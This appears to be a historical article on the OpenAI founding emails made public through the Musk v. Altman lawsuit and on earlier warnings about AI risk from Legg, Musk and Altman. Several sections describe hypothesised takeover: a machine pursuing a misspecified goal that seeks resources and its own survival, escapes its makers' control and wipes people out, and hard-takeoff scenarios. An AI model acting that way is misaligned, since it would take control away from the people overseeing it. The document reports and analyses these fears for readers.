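# The OpenAI founding emails and AI developers' early warnings about dangerous technology

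## The people, the organisations and the documents

The OpenAI founding emails are messages that the founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sent one another from May 2015, together with text messages, notes of calls and extracts from a private journal. They became public in stages between March 2024 and May 2026. Some came out through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the others of betraying the organisation's charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI published other documents itself, in its own defence.

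Several of the people who wrote the emails had publicly warned that advanced AI might be catastrophic before they set out to build it. The emails are the closest thing to a record of how they reasoned about that danger among themselves.

### The people and their laboratories

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Nine people matter most to the history of OpenAI and its rivals.

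- Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX. He was OpenAI's best-known early donor, left its board in February 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.
- Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator ("YC" in the emails), a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, when he proposed the laboratory to Musk. He has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him.
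- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did much of the early recruiting and kept the journal that Musk's lawyers later quoted.
- Ilya Sutskever came from Google to be OpenAI's chief scientist and wrote most of the technical emails. He left in 2024 to start another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.
- Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI. She later sat on OpenAI's board, and she and Musk have children together.
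- Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's first researchers. Musk hired him away to Tesla in June 2017, so his emails of 2018 are a Tesla employee's advice to his employer.
- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014. When OpenAI's founders name one person who might win the race to advanced AI, it is usually Hassabis.
- Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's co-founders, was writing about the dangers of advanced AI years before OpenAI existed.
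- Dario Amodei did research at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020 and then, with other former OpenAI staff, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Two of Musk's employees also turn up often as go-betweens: Sam Teller, his chief of staff, and Jared Birchall, who manages his money.

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, and much of the correspondence is about how to change it. It began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns; anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Since 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit controls it and owns part of it. The founders were discussing this form in 2017, calling it a "B-corp". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early corporate investor, was also a defendant in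 the lawsuit.

### AGI, capability work and two meanings of safety

The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and also feared it. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Their terms for it varied at first. In 2015 Altman used "general AI", Musk used "strong AI", and the launch announcement used "digital intelligence". By April 2018 Altman was circulating a draft Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, that defined AGI as systems able to "outperform humans at most economically-valuable creative work". This defines AGI by its output, so a system could qualify without being conscious or having anything like human motives. A reader who pictures a thinking machine from a film will misread some of the emails.

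Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work to make them safe. OpenAI made this distinction in its 2019 staff list, when about a hundred people worked on capabilities, safety (meaning that systems should share human values) and policy. The distinction was less clear in its planning. A year earlier, Brockman had listed three things that OpenAI must build, and he included safety as one part of the third, "best software team", alongside algorithms and public demonstrations.

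The founders used the word "safety" in connection with two different dangers. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can correct it. The 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company refers to this danger with the phrase "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator". The other is concentration of power, in which whoever controls advanced AI gains lasting power over everyone else. Altman meant this one in June 2015, when he recommended "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

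A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse. If everyone has powerful AI, nobody has a monopoly on it, but many more people can build or release a system that escapes control. Keeping it inside a single careful laboratory reduces the chances of an accident but puts a great deal of power in one place. When one of the founders calls a plan safe, he often does not say which danger he has in mind.

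### The releases

OpenAI (2024) published the first emails on 5 March 2024, the week after Musk first sued, in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders signed the post, which included four emails to support its account. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, wrote that the aim was to use Musk's own words to show that he had favoured a for-profit business and had pressed for billions of dollars. The post was also meant to show that Musk had agreed early on that OpenAI need not share its science. VentureBeat called the emails "heavily redacted".

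A much larger set came out in November 2024 as exhibits, documents that a party submits to the court as evidence. It contains Altman's original proposal of May 2015, the quarrel of September 2017 over who would control the company, and the drafts of 2018 and 2019. Most of it is now easiest to read in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong. The page credits these emails to the court documents without naming the side that filed them. Zilis addressed her briefing notes on OpenAI to Musk and copied only Teller, so at least those notes came from the files of Musk's camp. The parties used the emails to support or rebut the claim that OpenAI's leaders had promised Musk a nonprofit.

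OpenAI published a second collection on 13 December 2024, this time using its thesis as the title, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI (2024) was responding to a new filing by Musk, which it called his fourth attempt in under a year to recast his claims. It arranged emails and phone messages as a timeline and put its commentary before each one, so the reader sees OpenAI's interpretation before the document.

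The next documents came from Brockman's private journal. Musk's lawyers had obtained it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and they quoted pieces of it in a filing in January 2026. On 16 January OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which shows the lawyers' quotations in blue and OpenAI's own emphasis in red. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the call notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", and he suggests a B-corp as one option. OpenAI's complaint about selective quotation is fair on that point, because the omitted words change the meaning. But OpenAI chose where its own extracts began and ended, and one of them has a gap in the middle. The longer text doesn't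 always help the company either, since it includes Brockman's admission about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out".

The trial brought the last and widest release of documents. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California told the lawyers to make every admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. each day. Jury selection was set for 27 April, and the first exhibits appeared on 29 April. The Verge's running list, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), includes tax returns, a building lease, a letter thanking Musk for four donated Teslas, and founders' emails that neither side had published in 2024. These emails include an October 2015 exchange about a "Safety Board" and a November 2015 exchange in which Musk proposed the name "Freemind".

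Each side chose its trial exhibits to persuade nine jurors. They could use only documents on lists filed beforehand. Musk and OpenAI each had just 24 hours to present their cases, and Microsoft had eight.

The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, narrowed the choice further. In a separate order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) excluded a group of exhibits and barred OpenAI's witnesses from describing what the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided about its restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers also limited what an expert witness could tell the jury about catastrophic risk, over the protest of Musk's lawyer, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Because the trial was about a charity and its money, the jury did not have to decide whether the founders were right to fear AI, and nobody had much reason to enter documents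 relevant only to that question.

### How far the text can be trusted

In the sections below, quotations from the emails and messages released in 2024 follow the LessWrong compilation. Quotations from Brockman's journal follow OpenAI's longer extracts, and those from documents that became public only at trial follow The Verge's list.

An AI tool made the first transcription for the compilation. The compiler then checked every email against the original and found that the tool had corrected one of Altman's typos without flagging it and had dropped one message from a tangled thread. The compiler considers the text safe to quote without checking the source, except for the exact order of threads and who received copies.

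Comparison with other versions mostly supports this. The joint letter that Sutskever and Brockman sent in September 2017 exists in a court version, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces with its headers, and in a version that OpenAI posted in December 2024. In the court version, the two men were about to make a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement" (a promise not to poach staff). OpenAI's version has "even the non-solicit agreement", in brackets. It also gives all three replies the same time stamp, although Altman's came the following morning. The compilation agrees with the court version.

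A more awkward conflict is over who wrote, in a text message of 4 September 2017, that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about his share of the company. OpenAI's commentary attributes the line to Zilis, while the LessWrong compiler attributes it to Brockman. The difference matters a little because Zilis was Musk's go-between and Brockman was bargaining against him.

### What is missing

Many of the emails that OpenAI released are partly redacted. In July 2017 Brockman set out a three-stage future for OpenAI that ended in a "Government project", and the lines immediately after that are redacted. Some of the redacted names have since become public. The 2024 court release hid who wrote a January 2016 email criticising OpenAI's plans to publish its work, but the trial exhibits, and later Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identify the writer as Hassabis. The redacted name in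 Musk's December 2018 email, which lamented that humanity's future was in one man's hands, was also Hassabis.

Much of the decision-making took place in conversation rather than in writing. Musk's whole written answer to the proposal that became OpenAI was "Probably worth a conversation". In 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a plan for getting ahead on hardware was "best to discuss on a call", and in December 2018 Altman offered to talk about fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". The only records of such conversations are notes and later recollections. For instance, OpenAI reported that Musk said on a 2017 call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI cited no document for the remark, and Musk was suing the company when it published the claim.

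One commenter under the LessWrong compilation took the lack of any sustained argument about ethics or strategy in the emails as a sign that no such argument took place, and that people at the top improvise. Another called this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had both met Bostrom in 2015. The second commenter has the stronger case, since a gap in the emails is poor evidence that the founders hadn't thought about these questions. But the reply shows only that the founders were familiar with the arguments, and the only evidence of how they weighed them in 2015 is a few short messages.

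The compilation also has no messages between March 2019 and October 2022, when OpenAI took its first billion dollars from Microsoft and released the language model GPT-3. The trial exhibits add a few texts between Musk and Altman from 2020. Some people's views are missing even from the well-covered years. Altman told Musk in January 2018 that members of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about a fundraising scheme, yet the compilation has no message from anyone writing on that team's behalf. Legg and Amodei wrote none of its emails either, so their views have to come from public interviews and essays.

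DeepMind comes off worst in the emails, because the people describing it were trying to beat it and hire its staff. They present it throughout as a competitor to fear, and apart from one email by Hassabis, it has no chance to answer. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to Hassabis there, responded after the emails came out. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes him dismissing most of what they contain about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish". Although he was defending his old laboratory, the emails are good evidence only of what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind, and much weaker evidence of what it was doing.

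Because two opponents selected the documents, rather than a single party, each had the means and the motive to expose a misquotation by the other, as OpenAI did over the call notes. An outright distortion of a document that both sides held was therefore unlikely to survive for long. Omissions are harder to catch. If the founders ever had a long, inconclusive email exchange about how to keep an AI system under control, it would have helped neither Musk nor OpenAI to win, so neither would have had a reason to publish it.

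## Warnings by future lab founders before OpenAI, to mid-2015

By the time Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in May 2015, both men had told large audiences that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Legg had been giving smaller audiences the same warning for years. None of them was promoting OpenAI, which did not exist yet, but all three had relevant business interests. Legg had co-founded an AI company, Musk had invested in two, and Altman ran a firm that funded start-ups for profit.

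### Where the ideas came from

None of the three invented the argument. The statistician I. J. Good set out its core in 1965, in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, could design one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, has spent his career on it. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, and argued that people must learn how to make "Friendly AI", which is reliably safe for humanity, before anyone builds a powerful machine. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, first heard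 of the problem from this institute, and found that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware" of it, as he says in Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Bostrom gave the argument its fullest academic form in *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Altman recommended to their readers. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* contains a short version by Russell, a computer scientist, that doesn't involve consciousness. He worries about a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match human values, and that seeks resources and its own survival along the way.

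### Shane Legg, before and after he founded DeepMind

Legg told *Time* in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had first predicted human-level AI by 2028. He had been reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence".

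In comments from about 2008, Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether to solve Friendly AI before building a powerful machine. As Legg understood him, Yudkowsky wanted an extremely robust solution first. Legg thought this was risky because researchers without a concrete design to study would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful machine would take to build, so a group that waited for the solution would probably come second. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the whole idea of AGI safety was "nuts". If one of them was likely to build the first powerful AGI, he thought the sensible aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". He preferred a machine that "will only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

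This is close to what later sections call the counterfactual argument, the claim that building a dangerous technology is justified because others would build it anyway, and less safely. A commenter named Vladimir objected that nature doesn't care whether you maximised your chances, and kills you just the same. Legg replied that nature doesn't care how committed you are to Friendly AI either, if somebody else launches first. Which of them is right depends on how much good a partial effort does. If a half-safe machine is nearly as deadly as one built carelessly, building it first gains almost nothing. Legg thought a better outcome "might not be all that hard" to provide, given how careless the competition was, but the only evidence he offered was his conversations.

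On 31 October 2009, Legg described how the race might go wrong to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports his closing slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second). Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. In Wood's account, superintelligence might then arrive suddenly, when somebody moved an almost human-level program to the bigger machine. This would be a hard takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability that leaves little time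 to respond. Legg's last point was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

His remedy that year was an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. He thought that Yudkowsky's institute was betting on a single, heavily constrained project and would almost certainly fail. Under his plan, general ideas about safety would develop in the background and become the main concern once a team began to make serious progress. The plan therefore put capability work first and relied on somebody noticing in time when to switch to safety. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

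A year later Legg answered a questionnaire from a LessWrong member who was emailing experts to find out how aware they were of AI risks. The introduction mentioned his thesis and a prize but not his company. Assuming no war or disaster got in the way, Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction, he narrowed the question to extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and wrote: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." Quoting the 50% alone as a forecast would misrepresent his answer, because his point was that he didn't know. He did rank AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

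Legg said little about how a machine would become hostile. He thought a machine that decided to get rid of humanity would do so efficiently, and that prolonged suffering was unlikely. He was less sure of a hard takeoff than the Halloween slide suggests. He expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up first. After that, the machine might improve itself very fast or run into steeply diminishing returns.

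Legg called the question of whether to solve safety before AGI "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work. He wanted much more money for work on the risks, but thought the bigger obstacle was cultural, because few people took the prospect of human-level AI in their lifetimes seriously. He also worried about wider awareness, writing that there might be an arms race if large companies or governments began to "secretly panic".

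Legg had little to gain from saying this to LessWrong's readers, many of whom already agreed with him, and his uncertainty makes the answers more believable. But talk of danger did help his company screen job applicants. He told Time that he would bring up AGI and its risks in interviews to see how candidates reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Those who stayed calm had shown they could think beyond the current state of the art.

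### The conditions of DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The press reported that the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Hassabis later said the terms also ruled out military use. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, but the reviewer doubts that Suleyman had the political skills this required.

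Google did not publish the board's membership. A LessWrong member asked Legg for a follow-up interview that would include a question about the board, but he replied that DeepMind was not doing any media. Another member predicted that the board wouldn't matter because Larry Page and Eric Schmidt, who ran Google, seemed to care little about ethical questions. That prediction held up well. By later accounts, the board met only once, in 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk attending. DeepMind's leaders went on to negotiate for years for more legal independence from Google, but had not won it when the talks ended in 2021.

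The sale conditions still went further than a speech, because DeepMind's founders were asking Google to accept limits on what it had bought. But the board had no published members or powers, so it depended on Google's goodwill, and nobody outside could tell when it had stopped working.

### Musk in 2014, the open letter and the $10 million

Musk's warnings reached far more people than Legg's. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". On 2 August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) mentions both remarks in its report of a more famous one he made on 24 October 2014 at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference on aeronautics and astronautics.

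Less than fourteen months before Musk became co-chair of OpenAI, an audience member asked him whether he had any plans to enter the field of AI, according to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*. Musk did not answer yes or no. He said that people should be very careful, that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said, "It doesn't work out."

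Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, describes the fear as one of a technology that could quickly spin out of its inventors' control. Musk did not explain why a machine would do anything harmful or how it would escape the control of the people running it. His demon story does criticize the summoner for being overconfident. That criticism applies to careful builders at least as much as to careless ones, which makes it an odd warning from a man who was about to become a builder himself. Still, he seems to have meant it, since he was so absorbed that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

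Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the actor Ashton Kutcher had already put $40 million into Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. Musk had also owned part of DeepMind before Google bought it. Silicon UK reported that he told an interviewer he had made such investments to watch developments and didn't expect commercial results. His explanation is plausible, because even the whole $40 million was small beside his fortune, but the money still paid for capability work.

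In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on AI. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's three founders and many academic researchers signed it. The letter was far milder than anything Musk had said. In a passage quoted in the Wikipedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, the signatories argued that AI had advanced enough for researchers to study how to maximize its benefits to society, as well as how to make it more capable. The letter cited a precedent, a panel that the main American society of AI researchers had convened in 2008 and 2009. A longer document from the same effort, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, describes intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, much as Russell does.

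The letter recommended research and did not call for a slowdown. Someone could sign it whether they thought AI might kill everyone or merely wanted more reliable software. Hassabis's signature is therefore weak evidence of how much danger he saw, and it committed DeepMind to very little.

A few days later, Musk donated to the institute. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, says he gave $10 million of his own money "to study the danger". The institute distributed the money as research grants. Unlike his stakes in Vicarious and DeepMind, the gift could not earn him a return, and it funded work that few other donors were supporting.

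### Researchers who thought the fears exaggerated

Many people who worked on AI thought these warnings were overblown. One of the earliest detailed replies came from Ben Goertzel, who had once been Legg's boss, was building an AGI of his own and advised Yudkowsky's institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) rejected the institute's belief that an AGI built without a proof of friendliness would almost certainly end the human race. He accepted that some AGIs could be dangerous, but thought the institute had never set out a rigorous case for near-certain doom. He thought researchers would learn how to make such systems behave by experimenting with early, weak ones. Legg agreed that safety work needed a concrete system to study, but the two differed over whether there would be enough time between the weak systems and the dangerous ones.

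After Musk's speech, the most common objection was about timing. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had founded several companies, argued in November 2014 that people worried about AI were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards a machine with its own intentions, which he thought was centuries away. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both had an interest in calming such fears, since Brooks sold robots and Ng ran a large AI laboratory, and public fear of AI would have been bad for both. But theirs was also the usual view among specialists. Legg recalled to Time that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, had thought his 2028 forecast "pretty crazy". By 2023 both expected human-level AI within five to 20 years.

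Other critics questioned the intelligence explosion itself. They argued that engineers have long used machine tools to make further machine tools, more precise than anything a person could produce by hand, and that this runaway improvement harmed nobody. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement is dangerous in itself. It is a weaker answer to Russell, who is worried about an improving machine's goals, because machine tools have none.

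### Altman's two posts, and a joke

Altman published the most complete argument of the three, in two posts on his blog. The first came out in late February 2015 and the second in the first week of March, judging by reports at the time from VentureBeat and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Dataconomy's headline shows how familiar calls for regulation had become since Musk's speech.

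In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. Unlike Musk, he explained how the harm would come about. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function" to optimise, and programs often do so in ways that nobody predicted, as he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. He argued that most goals, if you think about them for long enough, could make use of resources that people are using now, and that survival would help achieve many of them. A machine could therefore wipe people out without disliking them. Altman compared this to people washing their hands to remove bacteria, which they don't hate but which get in the way of their plans.

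Altman also answered the people who thought SMI was centuries off. He argued that nobody understood how human intelligence worked, so nobody could say with confidence how long it would take to copy it. It might come from a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case "we could be one algorithm away". Progress might look slow and then "go vertical". Altman admitted that it might also be gradual, and that SMI was probably still decades away. He was harshest about people who agreed that SMI would be very dangerous but felt sure that it was very distant or would never come, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking". Not knowing when SMI will arrive undermines Brooks's estimate of centuries, but it doesn't support a short timeline either.

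The second post set out a remedy. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, wanted the US government and all others to regulate SMI, and made five proposals:

1. Governments should watch for groups that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to explain how they work.
2. Beyond a certain checkpoint, the law should require safeguards. Altman's examples were computers with no outside connection, a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and outside review of some of the code.
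3. The first SMI should operate under fixed rules. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI in development but do nothing about it, and should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that comply should receive generous research funding, especially for safety work.
5. Somebody should plan for a long future alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could see was some kind of merger between people and machines.

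Altman pointed out many of the problems himself. He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link", and wrote that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first SMI. He didn't discuss the fact that, under those rules, a machine that could detect a rival but not act against it would give no protection unless governments were ready to respond to its warnings. He also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", but didn't say who would decide which were which.

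His own interests were more mixed than those of a company selling AI. He expected the rules to work partly through investors, because most venture firms do not want to break major laws, and he ran a well-known venture firm. But he also asked for "minimal drag on innovation", and his fourth proposal would send public money to the sort of laboratory he would soon propose to Musk. Nothing in the posts shows that he had one in mind.

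In the two posts, Altman worried about criminals who might use AI against financial markets or air traffic control, and about machines that behaved unpredictably. He hardly mentioned concentration of power in either post, but by June he was privately recommending a "distributed" future to Musk.

At the end of the second post, Altman thanked the people who had read his drafts, "especially Dario". Dario Amodei was then a researcher at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned Tallinn about Yudkowsky's institute in 2011, also read drafts, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute when Altman wrote the post. So Altman had tested his argument on people who knew the subject well, though the acknowledgement does not show which parts of it Amodei agreed with.

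In June 2015 Altman joked at a conference held by the home-rental company Airbnb that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". Published versions of the sentence differ slightly. The joke shouldn't be treated as a forecast, but Altman had already made both points seriously in writing. In March he had written that a good outcome was possible but "not the default case", and that money for research should go to groups that followed the rules. He had emailed Musk his proposal for an AI laboratory a few days before he made the joke.

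## The 2015 emails: why people who feared AI decided to build it

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email with the subject line "question". He had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI", and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", a reference to the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He added that the laboratory would obviously comply with all regulation and support it aggressively.

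Altman did not mention danger in the email, although he had warned of it on his blog three months earlier. He also gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable or that Google was the wrong company to build it. He probably assumed that Musk already agreed. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) describes how Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind and, after failing, hosted dinners to discuss how to counter Google and promote AI safety. This is Musk's account, written nine years later to support the allegation that Altman only pretended to share Musk's fears, but it would explain why Altman did not argue his case in the email.

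The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits better than Altman may have intended. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, and Altman reasoned the same way about Google. The scientists finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered, when that reason no longer applied.

### The plan of 24 June

A month later Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces from the court file. Musk answered that night, "Agree on all".

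The mission was to "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", which to an engineer means part of the design from the start. He did not suggest anyone to work on safety, or any test that a system would have to pass before the laboratory used it. The team would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View.

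Altman's actual safeguards concerned people and money. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five governors would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Whoever ran the team day to day would probably not be a governor, which was a sensible way to keep the person building the system from also judging how to use it. But Altman had described the plan as the "distributed" version of the future, and it left the hard questions about the most powerful machine in the world to five technology entrepreneurs who had no obvious claim to settle them, except that Altman trusted them.

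The arrangement for pay was cleverer. In May, Altman had wanted to reward researchers "if it works", but in June he proposed giving them shares in Y Combinator's start-ups instead, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this "should eliminate some of the conflict", and he was right, because a researcher who won't get rich from a system has less reason to keep quiet about its faults. Musk complained in November that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". The first offers still combined $175,000 a year with 0.25% of each batch of start-ups. By February 2016, according to an email from Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, new recruits were getting the same salary and a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. A performance review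 determined the size of the bonus, so pay once again depended partly on the work.

Altman's last point was about an open letter. Musk's lawyers say that in early March 2015, about when Altman published his second blog post, he asked Musk to help draft the letter, which would urge the US government to regulate AI, and that the two men began asking Musk's contacts to sign it. In June, Altman preferred to wait for the laboratory "to get going" and then release the letter with a message beginning "now that we are doing this". He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

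Waiting would make the request for regulation more believable, because a laboratory would be asking the government to restrain it too, unlike people who didn't have one. But it also meant that the laboratory would start work before there were any new rules, and would have a stake in those rules by the time it asked for them. The letter does not come up again in the compilation's 2015 emails, and the launch announcement does not mention regulation.

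*Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports Musk's claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to press for AI regulation. Musk's lawyers say he approached Obama in 2015 and add that "regulation never came".

### The second key

In October, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, Altman suggested that Musk start with a commitment of $100 million. He also proposed a Safety Board, with the two of them as its first members and perhaps three more people joining over the following year. The board would be the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous, as in a missile silo where two officers must turn their keys together. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction.

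By 20 November the Safety Board had become an ordinary board of directors, which would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the three of them. Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This was weaker than the arrangement he had described in October. Sutskever was going to lead the research he would be judging, so his consent would not be an independent check. The rule also applied only to release, and a machine that escapes its makers' control could do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

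Musk replied within two hours and ignored the clause. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity, would probably be better. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit, and it also ignored the clause in its commentary.

OpenAI's 11-page bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, contain no rule about dangerous technology or about releasing research. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The bylaws put the whole organisation under the board's direction and let the directors create whatever committees they like. The only committee the bylaws require is one to oversee the audit, once revenue reaches $2 million a year.

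The directors could still have forbidden a release, since their general powers covered everything OpenAI did. But the missing clause would have required staff to ask them first. The bylaws require the board to meet only once a year, so it could easily learn about a release after it had happened. The employment contracts may have required staff to ask, but Brockman's covering note to recruits, which he showed Musk on 22 November, mentions an agreement on confidentiality and inventions and no rule about dangerous work.

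The board's membership changed as well. The registration form lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, who was OpenAI's chief operating officer. Neither Sutskever nor the two outsiders are on it.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, does not mention safety either. It gives the purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, which OpenAI would open-source for the public benefit "when applicable". This text appears in the copy filed in California, which bears Delaware's stamp from that day, and Musk's lawyers quote the same text. The Verge's list has different wording for the certificate, with a promise to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AI. That wording probably comes from a later amendment.

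### Which safety language reached the public

The founders wrote the launch announcement largely for the people they hoped to hire. Brockman told Musk on 22 November that the message should appeal to researchers, and that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk also wanted a version for the general public, but on 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He and Altman each drafted an opening, and the announcement came out on 11 December.

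| Version | On spreading AI | On concentrated power | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December | "as broadly as possible" | "not overly concentrated" | Nothing |
| Altman's draft, an hour later | "as broadly as possible" | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | Nothing |
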